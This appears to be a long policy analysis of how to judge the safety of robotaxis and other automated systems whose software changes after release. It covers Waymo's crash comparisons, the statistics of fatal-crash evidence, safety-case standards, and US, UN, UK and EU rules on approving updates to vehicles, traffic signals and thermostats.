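Both Waymo's comparison and the IIHS study rely on crash reports that the companies write themselves. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to sort such reports by crash type. In 26 crashes, the coded data on where the vehicles touched showed that the automated car had hit the other one. Using the written descriptions, the model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven of these crashes. Jang attributes this to the way operators frame events, which may also influence human readers.

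Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the federal data. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes they had coded as reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest, and concluded that their method was conservative. But the last group is by far the largest. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, the police were involved in about 83 of them rather than 64, and the reduction would fall from 68% to 59%.

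Empty cars also affect the injury figures, because fewer people can get hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. Only 6 of the 31 crashes with empty cars caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 with passengers. If that share had been the same for empty cars as for occupied ones, the reduction in crashes with an injury or unknown outcome would have been about 66% instead of 75%. Across all operators, Jang found that occupancy accounts for about 42% of the difference from human drivers in how often a crash causes an injury. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. That is a good answer for crashes in general, but it doesn't show how many injuries the cars prevent.

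The choice of roads is a more serious limitation. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison excludes freeways for both human drivers and Waymo's cars, so the reductions provide no evidence about the freeways where Waymo's cars entered closed lanes in 2026. They also provide little evidence about driving in snow, because none of the five cities gets much of it.

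Others object that the average human driver is a low bar. Teoh and colleagues note that the benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a fleet "safe". Fitzgerald (2026) would rather invest in public transport, citing an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. Average drivers are the right comparison for estimating the effect of replacing ordinary car trips with robotaxis, but they are less suitable for deciding how well a robotaxi ought to drive.

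No such comparison is possible for other operators, because they do not publish enough mileage data. Waymo's record cannot vouch for a competitor's software.

### How many miles would prove that deaths are rarer

Injury crashes are common enough to compare, but deaths are not. Let *r* be the rate of fatal crashes per mile. If they happen independently, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is

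e^(−*rn*).

This chance falls below 5% when *rn* exceeds ln 20, or about 3. If a fleet has driven *n* = 3/*r* miles without a fatal crash, we can therefore be 95% confident that its fatal crash rate is below *r*.

The US death rate has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At 1.2, the formula gives

3 / 0.000000012 = 250 million miles.

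Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this argument well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Their figure was 275 million miles, based on the slightly lower death rate at the time.

Showing a modest improvement over human drivers takes far more driving. If a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, the expected gap in deaths, 0.2*rn*, has to exceed about 1.645 × √(0.8*rn*), the margin for chance at 95% confidence. This requires about 4.5 billion miles, during which about 43 people would die.

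Waymo's cars have driven more than 250 million miles and have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. Waymo did not cause the crash, but the comparison with human drivers counts crashes regardless of fault for both.

The national death rate is also a poor match for this count, which concerns vehicles involved in fatal crashes on city streets. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4,895 such involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Beating that rate at 95% confidence takes the following distances:

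| Fatal crashes in the fleet's record | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 285 million |
| 3 | 350 million |

Waymo's data include about three crashes with a serious injury or death, so between one and three were fatal. If only one was fatal, 271 million miles would be just enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, but not if two or three were. Waymo itself says it has too few miles for such a result.

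### New software and old miles

All these calculations assume that the same system drove every mile, which is a weak assumption after the school-bus regression. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, partly because separating them would leave too few miles for each release.

Waymo's figures allow a rough comparison of its newer and older software. An earlier version of the data ended in December 2025, at 170.7 million miles. Subtracting it from the current version leaves about 100 million miles, nearly all from the first half of 2026. Over these miles, the cars had about 0.61 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.71 before, while airbag crashes rose from 0.28 to 0.32. The count of serious crashes did not rise, although some may be missing because Waymo was still waiting for police reports. The newer software was therefore about as good on average as the older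 versions.

Waymo has much less time to show that a single release is safe. The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week. Over that distance, average human drivers would have 15 injury crashes, while Waymo's cars have about three. If a release doubled Waymo's injury crash rate, the whole fleet would have to drive for about a month before the company could be reasonably sure of the increase. Driving 136 million miles without a fatal crash would take the fleet 34 weeks, and by then Waymo would probably have replaced the software.

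Waymo bases part of its argument on simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids typical human mistakes. The simulations can't reveal mistakes peculiar to the software, such as driving between cones, because none of the reconstructed crashes began that way.

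Outside testers can look for those mistakes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The software showed 6 of 14 required skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average driver. The tests also uncovered previously unknown dangerous situations. The study did not include Waymo's software, and a system that crashes a thousand times less often is much harder to examine this way.

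The other response is staged release, in which a few cars receive the new software first. If 1% of the fleet, driving 40,000 miles a week, received a version with ten times the usual rate of injury crashes, those cars would have about one injury crash a month. A first week without one would therefore be weak evidence that the version is safe. The maker has to watch for problems that are more common than crashes, such as hard braking or traffic violations, before it extends the release.

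### A child struck near a school in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, according to NHTSA (2026). The child ran towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries.

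NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car had driven cautiously enough, given the time of day and the school and children nearby. The agency is also examining how the software is meant to behave near schools, whether it keeps to speed limits there and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB opened its own investigation.

Waymo said in a blog post that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. According to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Waymo calls this imaginary driver NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict".

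If both cars brake at 8 m/s², the Waymo car slows from 17 to 6 mph in about 3.2 metres, and the imaginary driver's car slows from 17 to 14 mph in about 1.2 metres. The imaginary driver therefore starts braking 2 metres later, a delay of about a quarter of a second at 17 mph. The whole difference between the two impact speeds depends on that delay, so a small error in the assumed reaction time would change that difference a lot.

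In the comparison, the human driver also arrives at 17 mph. If this driver takes one second to react and hits the child at 14 mph, the child must have appeared about 8.8 metres ahead. A driver who had slowed to 12 mph because of the school and the parked SUV would travel 5.4 metres in that second and another 1.8 metres while braking, and so would stop before reaching the child.

The car may well have reacted faster than a person could, but NHTSA's main question is whether it should have been going more slowly. A model that starts when the child appears does not cover the car's approach speed. *Waymo Says It Built A Better Benchmark For Comparing Robotaxis To Humans* reports that in June 2026 Waymo presented a "Reference Driver", developed with TU Delft in the Netherlands, which also represents how a careful driver behaves before a crash. Such a model could be used to judge the approach speed,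 but somebody has to decide how much a careful driver slows down outside a school.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim about a particular system and use, such as "these cars are acceptably safe as driverless taxis in Austin". Its authors divide the claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. For school buses, part of a safety case might look like this:

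| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The cars stop for loading school buses and stay stopped |
| Argument | The software recognises the bus and its signals, no other rule overrides the stop, and remote assistants answer correctly |
| Evidence | Recordings of different buses, closed-loop tests, audits of the assistants' answers |
| Indicator | Violations per 10,000 encounters with loading buses |

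Each step in the argument is an assumption that can be false. In Austin, for example, a rule overrode the stop, and an assistant gave a wrong answer.

The indicator is meant to reveal such errors before anyone gets hurt. Suppose the safety case assumes at most one violation in 10,000 encounters, and the fleet has 2,000 encounters a week. Violations should occur no more than about once every five weeks, and the chance of two or more in the same week is under 2%. Two in one week would be a good reason to re-examine the safety case, even if both cars missed every child by a wide margin. Austin's cameras alone recorded about 1.5 violations a week in the autumn of 2025.

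Waymo's top-level claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". The company says it breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and checks every candidate release against them. It uses the crash comparison afterwards to test whether this process works. Waymo does not list the criteria on its hub, so outsiders can't tell whether the school-bus violations or the closed-lane entries breached any of them.

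The people who want to release a product usually write its safety case, so they may look for evidence that supports their claim that it is safe and overlook evidence against it. An independent assessor can help if they have access to the evidence and the developer has to answer their objections.

### UL 4600, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety case itself. The case must contain claims, arguments and evidence covering the whole life of an automated product, including maintenance and remote staff. The standard also lists many hazards and common mistakes for developers to consider. The developer has to define safety performance indicators, update the case as field data arrive and have it assessed independently. Philip Koopman, the critic of Waymo quoted in earlier sections, was the standard's main technical author.

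ISO 21448 (2022) covers systems that cause harm even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera that works perfectly may still fail to show a car in fog. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such failures and for foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. The standard distinguishes known from unknown scenarios and dangerous from harmless ones. Developers should reduce known dangers to an acceptable level by redesigning the system or restricting its use. They should then search for unknown dangers with varied tests, and keep searching after release.

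ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers machine learning in road vehicles. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the learned component and to show that the training and test data suit them. Developers also have to analyse how the component can fail, monitor it in use and assemble the results into an argument that it is safe. For a component that detects school buses, they would have to show that the data include enough makes of bus, flashing patterns and angles of approach.

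None of the three sets a maximum crash rate. A developer can follow all of them and still choose an acceptance criterion that the public would reject. They add a written criterion and a record of the reasons for it, which an assessor or a regulator can challenge.

### A good average and a repeated failure

Waymo's cars drove into a flood and entered closed freeway lanes 13 times in the first half of 2026, while their average crash rate on city streets stayed low. Smart Cities Dive suggests that news of such incidents may overshadow the cars' overall safety. But the incidents are consistent with a low crash rate, because a dangerous mistake can be too rare to affect the average.

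Suppose the fleet illegally passes 20 school buses a week, and each pass has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring a child. That would add 0.002 injury crashes a week to the three that Waymo's cars already have, an increase of less than 0.1%. Nobody could tell from the crash rate whether Waymo had eliminated the fault or doubled it.

If Waymo stopped all its cars for a week and average human drivers covered the same 4 million miles, there would be about 12 more injury crashes. The lower average crash rate is therefore a strong argument against withdrawing the whole fleet because of school buses, but no argument against Koopman's narrower proposal to keep the cars away from bus stops at scheduled times, which would eliminate few trips. It also matters who is at risk, because a child getting off a bus or a road worker behind a row of cones gains little from safer taxi rides elsewhere in the city.

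If a failure continues after a repair, an inadequate repair has passed the company's tests. Other claims in the safety case rely on the same tests, so the failure casts doubt on those claims too.

The average is least informative about rare disasters. Suppose a fault makes a car drive at speed into a road crew once every 200 million miles, killing five people each time. That alone would cause 2.5 deaths per 100 million miles, twice the US death rate. Yet a fleet with this fault would have about a 26% chance of driving 271 million miles without such a crash. Repeated entries into closed lanes can reveal the fault while the crash record still looks excellent, so they are a reason to restrict freeway driving before anyone is hurt.

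## Laws on systems that change after approval

Laws differ on who must approve, or at least be told of, a change in how a system behaves once it is in use. US robotaxi companies can usually change their software first and report it later, if at all. Waymo returned its cars to freeways in June 2026 without needing federal approval for the repair that was supposed to keep them out of closed lanes. European vehicle law more often requires official approval beforehand. Many changes to traffic signals and home heating are left to the city or the manufacturer.

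### Self-certification and recall in the United States

No US agency approves an ordinary car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can test it afterwards and order a correction. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and airbags. None sets a minimum for how well an automated driving system must drive, so a company that changes its cars' driving policy has no standard to certify the change against and usually does not have to announce it.

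NHTSA does have to approve vehicles that lack equipment the standards require. On 30 July 2026 it allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to operate 2,500 vehicles for two years under closer oversight, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. This was the first exemption for commercial robotaxis built without standard features such as pedals (Fischer, 2026, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*). By contrast, Waymo needed no federal approval for the August 2025 update that made its cars drive past school buses.

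Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies, under a standing order, to report certain crashes involving an ADS or driver assistance. In 2026 the agency asked for the paperwork approval behind these reports to be reinstated for three years (NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*). AAMVA (2026), the association of state motor vehicle administrators, supported the request and called the order NHTSA's main source of timely, mandatory data. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises an amended version of the order for dropping some reports and doing little about under-reporting. The order applies only to crashes, so companies do not have to report under it when a robotaxi passes a loading school bus without hitting anyone.

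A company must report a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists. Much therefore depends on how long the company takes to decide, and by then it may already have changed its cars:

| Waymo recall | Change to the cars | Decision to recall |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with gates and chains | New software, 7 November–26 December 2024 | 1 May 2025 |
| School buses | New software, 5–17 November 2025 | 2 December 2025 |
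| Flooded roads | Restriction, 20 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | Restriction, 19 May 2026; new software, 16–29 June | 8 June 2026 |

In the first case, Waymo's decision came 18 weeks after the last car received the new software. The company made it "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*.

Waymo can apply a remedy before it files with NHTSA because it owns all the cars and doesn't have to wait for anyone else to accept an update. In its school-bus filing, Waymo explained that it has no owners or dealers to notify. Acting first improves safety because the faulty software spends less time on the road, but NHTSA may then learn the details of a repair only after cars are driving with it.

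The follow-up reports do little to fill that gap. NHTSA reminded Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that a recall requires eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. These reports mainly give the number of vehicles that have received the remedy, which is useful when owners have to visit a workshop. But a company that updates its own fleet reaches 100% within days, and that figure doesn't show whether the remedy works.

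### California's permits

Federal law leaves licensing, registration and traffic rules to the states. California uses this power to require permits before driverless cars can carry the public. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to the Department of Motor Vehicles for a deployment permit. Under the rules of April 2026, each test phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). A passenger service also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission.

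Fifty thousand miles of driving can reveal a system that drives badly, but that is too short a distance to detect one that is slightly worse than a person. At the human benchmark used earlier, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, average drivers would have about 0.19 injury crashes over that distance.

The DMV's permits apply to an operational design domain, meaning the areas and conditions in which a company's cars may drive. The company needs consent to add new areas or conditions, but generally not to release a routine software update on streets where its cars already drive. An update that makes the cars perform worse can therefore reach the public without the DMV having examined it.

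The 2026 rules mostly strengthen what authorities can do after something goes wrong. Since 1 July, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours. The DMV can also demand information through a "Preliminary Information Notice", according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV can also restrict part of a permit, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving in November. The Eno Center for Transportation reports that the Teamsters union has sued over the rules, arguing that the DMV did not properly analyse the economic and human costs of allowing driverless lorries.

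### United Nations rules on updates and automated driving

Japan, most of Europe and many other countries use type approval, in which a public authority approves a vehicle type before it goes on sale. They base much of their approval rules on regulations that governments negotiate at the United Nations, and they recognise one another's approvals.

UN Regulation No. 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to have an audited system for managing software updates, record which software each vehicle type runs, and assess whether an update affects anything an approval covers. If it does, the manufacturer must return to the approval authority before releasing the update. The regulation has been in force since 2021, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024.

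The weak point is that the manufacturer makes the first assessment. Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, unintentionally changed how its vehicles behaved around school buses. A manufacturer might judge a change like that to be minor and never show it to the authority.

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted a regulation for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, number 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs, is based on a safety case and a safety management system. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and the vehicle must record safety-relevant data (UN News, 2026). S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that the manufacturer's safety management must cover the whole life of the system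 and that the framework includes monitoring after deployment. An authority can therefore question how a manufacturer tests its updates without examining every update.

The regulation was probably not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News expected it to take effect about a month after adoption, but governments normally have six months from the UN's notification to object, so the earliest likely date is around the turn of the year. Even then, under the procedure quoted by the United Nations (2026), it will not apply in countries that object or choose not to apply it.

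A companion text is meant for countries that rely on self-certification, including the United States, where it has no effect until NHTSA turns it into a domestic rule. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes both texts in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but regards them as a beginning, not as proof that the technology works.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

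Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the British government must authorise a vehicle before it legally counts as self-driving. The vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The government must also publish safety principles meant to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

Each authorised vehicle needs a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how it drives. The company remains responsible after authorisation, including for an update that makes the car worse, even if the original version passed every test. The regulator can demand information, impose fines, and change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Withholding or falsifying safety information can be a crime.

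The Act largely leaves it to later regulations to specify which software changes a company must report or have approved. As of June 2025, the government planned to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

### Traffic signals under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act leaves driving software largely to vehicle-approval law, but it lists as high-risk any AI system intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic.

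Whether signal timing falls under this heading is debatable. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as directly protecting people or infrastructure without being necessary for the infrastructure to function. Software that holds a red light because a pedestrian is still crossing fits that description, but software that only shortens queues may not. However, the Act's definition also includes components whose failure endangers people, and a timing program that can shorten pedestrian green lights could endanger them if it failed.

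The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Staff must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, and override or stop it. In a traffic control room, they would need at least a reliable way to return a junction to a fixed signal plan. The system must also log events automatically, and the supplier and the authority that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. After a collision, an investigator could use the logs to compare what the detectors registered with what the software did.

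The supplier must assess the system against these requirements before it goes into use. For traffic systems, the supplier does this without an outside body. It must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the supplier did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

Changes planned in advance and covered by the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Suppose a supplier documents that its controller may relearn the green split every night, as long as each green lasts between 10 and 60 seconds and pedestrians keep their minimum time. The nightly changes need no new assessment if the first one covered that range. Letting the software skip a pedestrian phase would be outside the plan and require a new assessment if it affected compliance.

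This is a sensible way to regulate a system that is meant to adapt. Its value depends on how well the supplier tested the permitted range, because a signal timing can be within every limit and still be harmful, as in the max-pressure example with the failed detector.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The rules for the listed high-risk uses, which include road traffic, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Until then, suppliers of traffic systems have no duty under the Act to keep these logs or to reassess a modified system.

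### How American cities buy adaptive signals

No US federal agency approves the software that times a traffic signal. The federal Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices governs what drivers and pedestrians see, and it sets some limits on timing. For example, the length of the yellow light must not vary from cycle to cycle within a timing plan, so adaptive software may not shorten a yellow to lengthen a green. The city or state that owns the signals decides how to time them within such limits.

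A city usually writes its requirements into a tender, checks that the equipment meets state or industry standards, and tests the system on its own streets before accepting it. If the project uses federal highway money, the city must also do a systems engineering analysis, which sets out the requirements, alternatives and tests.

After a city accepts a traffic control system, its contract with the supplier determines who is told about updates. The city may have its engineers approve each new version or let the supplier install updates remotely. A careful contract would require advance notice, a test on recorded traffic and a way to restore the previous version. Federal rules don't require these clauses, and a small city may not have an engineer who can judge the test results.

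### Home heating: security, safety and compensation

In the EU, three laws cover different consequences of an update to a connected thermostat.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most others from 11 December 2027 | Protection against attacks |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Applies since 13 December 2024 | Danger to consumers |
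| New Product Liability Directive | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Compensation for harm |

The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Where technically feasible, they must deliver these separately from updates that change functions. An owner could then accept a security patch without also getting a new heating schedule.

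Under the Act, a maker has to reassess a product only if a change affects its cybersecurity or its intended purpose. If an update makes a learning thermostat start heating an hour later to save energy, the Act requires no new assessment, because the thermostat is as secure as before and still heats the home. This is true even if a frail resident now wakes up in a cold room.

Makers must already warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a severe security incident or a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. It is debatable whether a faulty update like the one that drained the batteries of Nest thermostats in 2016 would count, because it made an important function unavailable but nobody had attacked the devices.

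The General Product Safety Regulation fits such a fault better. It requires makers to consider a product's learning and evolving functions, where relevant, and the risk to vulnerable users such as older people. They must also act when a product turns out to be dangerous and report accidents that cause death or serious harm to health. But the maker itself judges whether the product is dangerous, and it may not know who lives in the home. In the United States, makers likewise need no approval for an update but must report defects that could create a substantial hazard.

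The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for a defect that its update introduces. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, which helps a claimant who has no access to the software. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discomfort or a higher heating bill. Older devices generally remain under the previous rules, so the directive may not cover a thermostat bought in 2024, even if the faulty update arrives in 2027.

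None of the three laws requires a maker to get approval or notify an authority before an update that changes only the timing or amount of heat. The AI Act could add duties from 2 August 2028 for AI that acts as a safety component in products such as gas boilers. That is the new date for components covered by sectoral safety law, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. An ordinary heating schedule would probably not count as a safety component.

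### Approval before use or correction afterwards

The best argument for requiring approval before release is that the people exposed to new software have not agreed to take part in a trial. A recall issued after a car has driven past a bus does not protect the child who was getting off. An outside examiner can also raise questions the developer has overlooked, such as which rule takes precedence when a car waiting for a bus also appears to block it.

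Waymo's record in California is a test of this argument, because the company held the state's permits when its cars stopped at dark traffic signals in San Francisco and when they drove into closed freeway lanes. Officials can examine only the conditions that they or the company think of. The permits also did not cover each new software release.

Approval can also delay a repair. If an official had taken 30 days to approve the school-bus hotfix, up to six more violations could have occurred in that time, based on Austin's rate of about 1.5 a week.

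The strongest arguments for correcting faults afterwards are speed and the fact that some faults appear only in use. Waymo restricted its whole fleet on the day one car drove into a flood. A rule requiring permission for every change could have kept the other cars on flood-prone roads for longer.

But a quick correction protects people only if it works. School-bus violations continued after Waymo's hotfix, and cars entered closed lanes again about three months after the June repair. NHTSA did not have to approve either repair before the cars used it. Somebody also has to notice the fault. A robotaxi company has recordings and a bus may have a camera, but if a smart home leaves a bedroom too cold, the only witness may be the person in it.

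The two approaches fit different kinds of change. A company should be able to restrict its system immediately, because a narrower operational design domain rarely creates a serious new danger. Outside approval fits better when the company wants to lift the restriction, because it then has a repair to show and the restriction protects the public while officials examine it. The company could install an urgent repair in the cars at once and keep the restriction until the review is complete. It would lose some business during that time, and regulators would need staff who can judge the evidence.

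### Proposals in Washington and Brussels

The US Department of Transportation published a non-binding national strategy for automated vehicles on 3 September 2026. The strategy promises the first federal safety standards for the competence of an automated driving system, according to the department's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. Fischer expects over-the-air updates to be addressed in separate guidance from NHTSA, which will be voluntary.

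NHTSA plans to begin by asking for public comments. The federal rulemaking agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, describes tests of driving behaviour that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle passes. A fixed test makes that possible, but developers can tune their software to it, and a car that stops for the bus used in the test may still misidentify a different one.

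In July NHTSA also announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with an SAE affiliate to develop performance standards. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety responded that the consortium's work should not replace binding federal rules.

Republican congressman Bob Latta's SELF DRIVE Act would require a safety case for each version of an ADS. The substitute text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (Bilirakis, 2026), would let NHTSA see the safety case on request but would not require the agency to approve it. Companies could leave out their procedures for assessing updates and returning to an earlier version, although these are among the most important parts of a safety case for software that changes every few weeks. The bill would also require every manufacturer to report its automated mileage each quarter,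 which would allow crash-rate comparisons that so far are possible only with Waymo's data.

The dispute is mainly about state powers. The bill would stop states from fully or partly banning the sale or introduction of an ADS whose maker has a compliant safety case, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. That could put California's permit system in doubt. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Congress it had "grave concerns" about such a broad claim of federal authority (Brooks (2026)). Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that the bill advanced by 12 votes to 11 in February, after Democrat Debbie Dingell withdrew her sponsorship. A House committee then left it out of its highway bill, and the Eno Center for Transportation thinks it is unlikely to pass in the current session.

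Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. He has also asked for mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing (Holland & Knight, 2026). Kevin Mullin, a Democrat from the San Francisco Bay Area, has proposed national standards to keep driverless cars out of the way of emergency crews. San Francisco's leaders support his bill, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

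The EU's main reform of 2026 was the delay to the AI Act. The European Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states adopted them in July (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). Supporters argued that companies could not comply until the technical standards were ready. That is a fair point for a supplier that has to test its traffic signals against a standard that does not exist yet, but keeping logs and providing an off switch depend much less on finished standards.

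The Commission has also proposed a single portal for incident reports under several EU laws, including the Cyber Resilience Act. The portal would save companies work but would not widen what they must report, so a thermostat update that leaves homes colder would still go unreported unless the maker judged it dangerous or someone was seriously harmed.
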